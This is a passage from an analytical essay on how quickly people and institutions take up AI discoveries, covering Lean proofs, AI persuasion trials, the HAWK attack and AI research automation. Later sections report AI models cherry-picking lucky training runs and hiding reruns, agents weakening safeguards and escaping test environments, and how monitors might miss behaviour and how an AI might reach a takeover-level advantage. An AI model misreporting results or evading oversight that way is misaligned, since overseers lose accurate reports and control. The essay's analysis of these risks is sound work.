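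Buzzard was delighted by the September result but kept working on his own formalization of the theorem. He explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic had used a 1995 exposition of the original proof, while he is formalizing a more modern one. Avigad and colleagues doubt that Anthropic's code has much lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the point of formalizing it was to produce something people could use to generalize the ideas and connect them to other mathematics.

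Even before AI, people trusted results they didn't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. No human had fully understood the proof, but mathematicians had relied on it for decades by the time a startup called Axiom Math formalized it in November. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine.

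A common objection to formal proof is that the computer may have checked the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Somebody would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

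The work needed to rule this out varies greatly. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, so there is little room for error. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof worked. This is better evidence than it sounds, because a list with a group missing would be false and so couldn't be proved.

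A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. One October paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked only that one example, while the accompanying papers also say that there are infinitely many such spaces.

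As of November 12, people had not finished the necessary tests on many of the October papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Formal proof therefore greatly reduces the need for understanding but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to understand the theorem's statement, though not its proof.

It could also make proofs easier to understand. Stan Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that how comprehensible a proof is depends largely on its length, given a library of ideas that the reader already knows. If *L* is the library and *P* the proof, we might look for the versions that minimize

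length(*L*) + length(*P*, given *L*).

A new definition makes the library longer, but it is worth adding if it shortens enough proofs. An AI could search for shorter versions of its own proofs and use Lean to check that each one is still correct. Length isn't all that matters, since Gómez-Serrano wanted to know which parts of the Navier–Stokes proof were important, and a shorter proof may not show this. Still, Letovsky's measure explains why a proof can be easy for the AI that found it and very hard for people, who have a different library.

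### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have had superhuman programs for longer than mathematicians have, and they have learned from them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human games captured poorly. They kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Then they gave four grandmasters positions that called for these concepts, showed them how AlphaZero would have played, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than they had on the first set.

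Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and Schut and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman program uses, but not how many of the others are beyond them.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied a much larger group in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of the improvement may come from players imitating programs, since a program rated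 the moves, but the improvement took only a few years.

The professionals still cannot beat the programs, so people can learn from a superhuman AI without catching up with it. The programs they learned from could recommend a move but not explain it in words. Mathematicians are better off because they can question an AI about its results, as Moshkovitz could question Astra about the Unique Games proof on the evening it came out.

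However, both the players and the mathematicians already knew a lot that was relevant. The Unique Games proof needed one strange device, which connected to a theorem that specialists already knew. A superhuman AI might produce a proof with fifty such devices, each building on the one before. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about how people learn, that proof would take far more than fifty times as long to absorb, because people couldn't connect the later devices to anything familiar until they had mastered the earlier ones. An AI could teach the devices in order, and much better than a badly written paper, but people would still need time to learn them, and Lean could check the whole proof long before they finished.

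### Fields without a proof checker

In most sciences, nothing like Lean can settle whether a claim is true. In 1944, Avery couldn't end his argument with Mirsky about traces of protein by giving him a formal proof that genes are made of DNA. The question was what was in the extract, and a proof checker can only establish what follows from the assumptions it starts with.

When AIs check informal arguments instead, they can miss major errors, even in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it. A biologist who asked several AIs to review a theory of aging would be relying on similar checks, and the AIs' agreement would be weak evidence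 if they all tended to miss the same errors. A superhuman AI would make fewer mistakes, but people would have no quick way to confirm that it had made none.

Outside mathematics, people are also slow to believe what they cannot explain, as Avery found. A good explanation from an AI would therefore make its discovery easier to believe as well as easier to understand. But a convincing explanation would also make a false claim easier to believe.

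Much of what helped mathematicians in 2026 would still be available. An AI can rewrite a bad paper in any field, answer a reader's questions, and teach the background she lacks. Simplification is less safe outside mathematics. A computer can confirm that a shortened proof still works, but a simpler account of a disease may leave out something that matters, and finding out could take another experiment.

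## Could it persuade people to adopt what they do not understand?

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had suspected that a toxin in their urine caused the illness, and he first gave lithium to guinea pigs largely because it helped dissolve one of the substances he was testing. His theory was wrong, but the drug worked, and doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder. Researchers still disagree about how it works.

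People and organizations can therefore act on a discovery without understanding it, but they may still be slow to do so. American regulators did not approve lithium for mania until 1970. A dose only a little above the effective one is poisonous, and several Americans had died in 1949 after using lithium as a substitute for table salt. Companies couldn't patent such a simple substance, so they had little reason to pay for trials. Doctors needed evidence that the drug was safe and a practical way to measure it in patients' blood, which a correct theory of mania would not have provided.

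### Routes to uptake

A superhuman AI would have five main ways to get people to act on a discovery they don't understand. It could demonstrate that the discovery works, ask people to trust its track record, pay them, find one adopter whose rivals would then have to keep up, or persuade them by argument.

Demonstration is usually the most convincing method, but it takes as long as the effect takes to appear. Lithium can calm a manic patient within a week or two, whereas a drug that slows aging might take decades to show results. Payment works best when few people bear the risk. Volunteers in early drug trials accept money to take unproven drugs, but a health service would want better reasons before giving the same drug to millions. Once someone has convinced the first firm, competition can spread a discovery through an industry very quickly, because a trading firm that sees a rival getting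 rich from a model nobody can explain can't risk waiting for the explanation.

A track record could do that, and it also weakens Polanyi's defense of scientists who ignore strange claims, because it makes the next claim better worth checking. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, *V* the value of finding out that it is, and *C* the cost of checking. The claim is worth checking if

*pV* > *C*.

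Suppose one in a thousand strange claims from unknown authors turns out to be right. If an AI has made a hundred equally strange claims and 95 were right, its next claim has about a 95% chance of being right, and it makes sense to spend up to 950 times as much on checking it as on a claim from an unknown author. Scientists could go on ignoring most strange claims and make an exception for the AI's.

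AI can also reduce *C*. In June 2026, four researchers published a possible attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages. The attack would have broken HAWK if several plausible assumptions were true. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent two days programming the attack with the help of AI models. His *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that when he doubled the size of the problem, a number that determines how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold. This was far too fast, and showed that one of the assumptions was wrong. Without AI, specialists might have spent much longer checking a claim like this.

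But a track record only supports claims similar to those in it. An AI that is nearly always right in mathematics, where Lean can catch its mistakes, could still be unreliable about medicine. People will also check an AI less often the more often it is right, so the AI (or its owner) could be honest for years and then use its reputation to pass off one important lie.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was one of nine signature schemes still in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find more schemes that quantum computers couldn't break. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) gave the next round of review about two years. On July 28, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

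According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model examined the crucial idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and the two eventually agreed.

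HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody had found one that an attacker could use until Claude did. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that this symmetry lets an attacker recover the key by solving a much smaller lattice problem than HAWK's designers had assumed necessary.

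The designers could check the attack without trusting Claude, because Anthropic also released a program that carries it out on a small test version of HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message with the recovered key to prove that the key works. The attack cuts the work of breaking this version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The full-sized versions are still impractical to break, but the designers confirmed that they were much weaker than intended. Restoring their strength would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

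The speed of the withdrawal is a little misleading, because Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June and they had at least four weeks to study it. The attack was also not far ahead of its time. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week.

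Another result by the same model, which Anthropic published on the same day, shows how much the demonstration mattered. It makes the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run the full attack, because the victim would have to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Claude developed it in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent nearly a month checking it before they were confident it was right.

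### The December announcement

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The NSA said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The same day, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other companies issued, supported a faster move.

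Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). But both companies have moved up the date for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Most people who responded to the NSA's warning did not know what the weaknesses were. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had to infer from the NSA's wording which systems were probably in danger. Within hours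 of the warning, somebody moved coins out of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year.

These people trusted the NSA rather than an AI's word, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also confirmed the discovery. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. So an AI may not need to convince the public of a discovery if it can convince a few experts whom the public already trusts, though those experts must be able to check it.

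HAWK and the December weaknesses were easy cases for this reason, and also because ignoring them would have been risky. A standard with an undiscovered flaw could end up in billions of devices, and foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Geneticists in 1944, by contrast, lost nothing they could notice by ignoring Avery. Acting on the cryptographic discoveries also took comparatively little effort, because nobody was using HAWK and the replacements for the older methods already existed. The NSA had even set a January 1 deadline in its migration plan before the discovery (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

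An AI would have a much harder time persuading doctors to adopt a new treatment for heart disease. They could not test it in an afternoon on a server, and they might kill people if they adopted it too soon.

### Persuasion by argument

When a quick demonstration is impossible, the AI could try to persuade people to act. Researchers have tested how persuasive current models are, mostly on political opinions.

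*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Relative to a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the position the model argued for. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

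The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the most persuasive models also became less accurate when told to rely on facts. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so the participants were to some extent adopting what they didn't understand. Larger models were more persuasive, but the trend implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about three points. That is some reason to doubt that a superhuman AI could talk people into anything, although the trend among 2025 models may not hold for an AI far beyond them.

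AI already outperforms the best human persuaders in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, and that advantage would matter less with an official who has a month to read both sides.

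Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking with an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised the share by 16 points. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already supported it. Signing takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

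### From opinions to institutions

A survey participant decides alone, but several people usually have to agree before a hospital or a ministry acts. Suppose each member of a committee of five has a 50 percent chance of approving a proposal, and talking to an AI raises this to 60 percent. If the members decide independently, the chance of a majority rises from 50 to 68 percent. If all five have to agree, it rises only from 3 to 8 percent. Persuasion therefore adds much more to the chance of approval when a majority is enough than when each of several offices can block the proposal.

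Institutions also have time to consult experts, and opponents of the proposal can use AI to argue against it. But an AI could talk to every staff member at once, learn which objections matter, and return with a better proposal. None of the trials tested this. The trials are good evidence that AI can shift stated opinions and prompt small actions, but weak evidence that it could get a regulator to approve something the regulator couldn't evaluate.

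The HAWK team changed its mind without needing to hear an eloquent argument. A superhuman AI may persuade people most effectively by making discoveries that are easy to check, then using the money and reputation they bring to get people to consider discoveries that are harder to check.

### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that uptake will remain slow. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which organizations change to make use of those products. Methods can improve within months, but they argue that diffusion takes decades because it depends on how fast people and institutions can change.

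They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main example is a tool that Epic, a health software company, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to be cautious about a system they can't understand, and regulators often require them to be.

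Even a safe and obviously useful technology may require people to reorganize their work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which gained them little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and trained and managed workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same pattern in AI. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

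They also point out that participants in most tests of persuasion have nothing at stake, and predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against this prediction, since AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. But people who give a little to Save the Children may not feel they are acting against their interests.

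The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often don't wait for their institutions. Doctors and lawyers had begun asking chatbots for help with their work long before their employers had a policy. Institutions can also move much faster when delay does serious harm. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and most people who took them could not have explained how they worked. But the companies still had to run large trials before authorization, and many people refused the vaccines.

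Another weakness of the argument from electricity is that it concerns old factories. A new company can organize itself around AI from the start, and its competitors must then adapt or lose customers. The change could still take years in an industry with expensive equipment or strict licensing.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much more dramatic change, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They doubt that this will happen soon. Their argument is therefore strong for the next few years of ordinary AI products, but it doesn't establish how institutions would treat an AI that had been right about everything those institutions could check.

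The evidence from 2026 fits parts of both views. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so individuals have adopted AI very quickly. Institutions have changed less. For many of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed, the bottleneck had moved to later stages of research.

The move to post-quantum cryptography is an even better example, because hardly anyone disputes that it is necessary. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA, and NIST published the first replacement standards thirty years later. Britain's timetable gives organizations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. After the December discovery, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept the timetable. Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

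Yet about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, Martin reports. A few companies supply most browsers, phones and web services. They added the new methods to their software, and automatic updates delivered them to users. Most of the people protected never chose to adopt the methods. An AI whose discovery could spread through software would have to persuade only those few suppliers, but if the discovery required every hospital to retrain its staff, the AI would have to persuade the hospitals one at a time.

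## Which discoveries could an AI use without any human uptake?

An AI doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt a discovery that it can use itself. Mendel could do little by himself with his laws of heredity, because most of their value lay in what other botanists and breeders would do with them. A superhuman AI might have help that he lacked, because copies of itself and other AIs could use its discoveries.

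### How a discovery passes between AIs

Copies of a model share its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Every copy therefore starts with the same knowledge and skills. But when one copy works something out during a task, the weights do not normally change. The discovery exists only in the text that copy is working on, so the other copies don't have it.

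The simplest way for one copy of an AI to share a discovery with other copies is to write it in a file that they read before they start work. Those copies have the background to follow it because they have the same weights, and another company's AI can read the file too. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and reading about a technique doesn't always make a model good at it.

Further training builds the discovery into the model's weights. A developer collects records of successful work and trains the model to produce more like them. Every new copy then has the skill without reading anything. AIs have begun to run this process themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings for Luna, select the processors and run the training script, though an OpenAI employee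 later qualified the claim.

AIs already have something like Henrich's cumulative culture on a small scale. Speedruns are public contests to train a small model as fast as possible, and entrants usually start from an earlier entry. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the nanoGPT speedrun as a public record of cumulative human effort. One of the deepest human contributions to it, a training method called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead in a similar contest for image recognition by adding new ideas to an existing entry.

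Most of what these AIs inherited came from people, so their work is still largely a branch of human culture. The October mathematics release is closer to a culture of AIs, because some of its proofs rely on other new results in the same release. Nobody has yet shown that AIs can keep building on their own results for many generations without people choosing the problems and correcting the mistakes.

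### Shared blind spots

Henrich worried that copies of an AI would be too much alike, and the image-recognition contest gives some evidence for this. Before Fable, the contest's researchers tried Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies. Most of the improvement these models made came from shortening the training schedule of the entry they started with. Every run of both models made nearly the same cut, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. A million more copies would probably have made the same cut.

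Copies sometimes disagree. One copy of Claude dismissed the idea behind the attack on HAWK, while another made it work. But checking each other's work is harder for copies than for people with different training. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If their mistakes were independent, three reviewers would all miss only one error in a thousand. But if half of the errors that one copy misses are missed by every copy, one in twenty will get through however many copies check the work.

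These errors accumulate when each result depends on the one before. If each has a chance *e* of containing a hidden mistake, the chance that a chain of *n* results contains none is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each result has a 2 percent chance of being mistaken, a chain of 50 results has only a 36 percent chance of containing no mistakes. A test that caught nine in ten mistakes would raise that to about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a culture of AIs would need tests that don't depend on the AIs' opinions.

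The discoveries an AI could use without people often come with clear tests. The AI can measure whether a program runs faster, and it can check a proof with the proof checker Lean. The risk of an unnoticed error is much greater for a theory of aging, which a million copies of the AI might refine for years (in their time) without finding out that it was wrong.

### What it takes to use a discovery

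Whether a discovery needs human uptake depends more on what somebody has to do to use it than on how advanced it is.

| Discovery | What the AI needs to use it | Who could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| A faster algorithm or program | The computers it already runs on | Whoever controls the computers |
| A trading strategy | Money and an account | Brokers, exchanges and regulators |
| A new protein, in small amounts | A hired laboratory | The supplier |
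| A new drug | Trials, production and patients | Regulators, doctors and patients |
| A new way to make chips | New machines and a factory | Suppliers, investors and governments |

Software is the simplest case. An AI system called TTT-Discover sped up one of the kernels (small programs for graphics processors) that AlphaFold uses. Its version was more than 15 percent better than the best human one. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the engineers who set the task called the result "legit" and thought its strategy was similar to that of the best humans but better executed. Anyone running AlphaFold could start using the new kernel at once, including an AI with its own copy.

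An AI can use a mathematical discovery without human uptake only if the discovery provides a procedure. A faster method for a common optimization problem would save computing time immediately, whereas a proof that a fluid's flow can blow up gives the AI no procedure to run.

A trading strategy also runs on a computer, and the AI never has to explain it. But somebody has to take the other side of each trade, and large orders move the price against whoever places them. A strategy that doubles a million dollars may therefore do very little for a hundred billion. In most countries, a person or company would also have to legally own the account.

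Some cyber operations need no human uptake either. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled compromised its hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run.

The people at a hired service don't have to believe in the discovery. If Avery could have paid a company in 1944 to measure the four units of DNA in a dozen species, its chemists could have done the job while still certain that genes were made of protein. The AI would have to persuade a supplier only that the order was legal, safe and paid for. This is uptake only in a very weak sense, and it avoids most of what delayed Avery, though a supplier can still do only what its tools allow.

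Drugs and new factories need human uptake, so the AI might leave them until it had earned the money for them from discoveries it could use on a computer.

### AI research

A better method for training AI is the most important discovery of this type. An AI company can find the method, test it and use it in its next model without convincing anyone outside. People inside the company don't need to know why it works either, since machine-learning researchers regularly adopt methods because the scores improve. The next model may then be better at finding further methods. Some limits on using these discoveries remain, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and a large training run takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power.

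AI can already do some of this work without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success also varied with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates of 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the agents may have improved less than the overall rates suggest.

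The value of a 46 percent success rate depends on whether the agent can tell when it has failed. A project that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed without help about once in 2,400 attempts. If the agent could recognize failure and try each task up to five times, the project would succeed more than 60 percent of the time. This assumes the tries are independent, which is too optimistic, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Still, the difference helps explain why agents do best at work with a clear test.

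People also chose and described the tasks in OpenAI's figures. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

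Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development led by its model Claude. That share was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself rated how automated they were, so a shared blind spot could have affected the result.

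METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were also improving faster, at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and attributes most of the increase to AI assistance. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Other people therefore can't check METR's finding about bottlenecks, which is the one that matters most for absorption limits.

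### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model can invent a training method without help. The group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

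On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seemed to come from methods already in Sol's knowledge. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and used the luckiest ones. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve centered on the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above it. The models' reasoning shows they knew that using lucky runs would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

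A culture of AIs could accumulate errors this way even in a field with good tests. Another copy that read either write-up would have come to believe that a useless method worked, and might have built on it. To prevent this, someone other than the discoverer has to run the test, and run it often enough. The image-recognition contest ran each entry 200 times, which makes a lucky result much less likely.

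Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra partly reconstructed SDPO and scored highest of all the models, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and gave up, much as Lederberg gave up on Avery's discovery when his bread mold would not transform. An AI can evidently know about a correct discovery, have everything it needs to use it, and still fail to make it work.

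The result is limited evidence because it concerns only one method and sets a high standard. SDPO is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method never get that far. The models also predate GPT-6. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but that progress has been exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise find that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

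OpenAI's figures and Epoch's result are compatible, because an agent can complete many tasks that a researcher gives it and still be poor at deciding what to try. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from research as a whole. Together, these sources suggest that AI research today has the opposite problem from genetics in 1944. Good new methods are scarce, and companies have a strong incentive to use one as soon as it works.

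A superhuman AI would by definition be good at finding new methods, so it would mainly have to wait for computing power to test them and train the next model. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the AI agents, but only 30 percent of the team's computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that computing power is already harder to do without than colleagues.

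### Chips, power and the off switch

Even an AI that used its discoveries without anyone's agreement would depend on people to supply and maintain its machines. Without electricity, it would stop at once, or when the backup generators ran out of fuel, usually after one to a few days. If chip production halted, the AI could no longer expand, but it could keep running for years on existing chips.

Maintenance is an intermediate case, because software can do only part of it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts but could not replace broken parts. Until robots can do that reliably, a data center without technicians would gradually lose capacity.

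The people who provide this support don't have to understand or approve of the AI's discoveries. A power company supplies a data center because the data center pays its bills. The AI's dependence on people therefore wouldn't stall its discoveries the way Avery's stalled, but it would let people stop the AI if they noticed a reason to.

People might not notice an AI using its own discoveries. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Such monitoring can work well, but it relies on software to decide what people see, and a monitor built from the same model as the agents might share their blind spots. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic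 behavior, and that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

Switching off an AI is easy while its owner controls every computer it runs on. If copies were running elsewhere, people would have to find them all, and the owners of those computers would have to agree to shut them down.

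## What would absorption limits mean for a decisive strategic advantage?

A delay of several years before a discovery had any effect would not by itself keep anyone safe from a superhuman AI. Whether it did would depend on who had to wait and what everyone else did in the meantime. This matters most for the largest danger people associate with such an AI, a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The holder would have this advantage even if it chose not to use it.

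Under this definition, an AI could hold the advantage and act for itself, or a state or company could hold it by controlling an AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that experts divide along this line. Those who hold what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superhuman AI first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect a similar pace of progress but think nobody will be able to control the resulting AI.

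To gain a decisive advantage from its AI's discoveries, a state would have to keep control of the AI, get its armed forces to use the discoveries, and live with the consequences. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity. A terrorist group might accept that, but no democracy would, so the weapon would give a democracy no usable advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state would also have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which is very hard against a country with nuclear weapons.

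A company would also have to contend with its own government. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a billion-dollar project that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

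An AI acting for itself might accept losses that no government would, and it would not need to convince any generals. But it would need to protect the computers it ran on, and at first it would have no army. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization without being able to give any state a reliable advantage over its rivals. Evidence that a state would struggle to dominate the world is therefore only weak evidence that an AI would struggle to do so.

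### The usable lead

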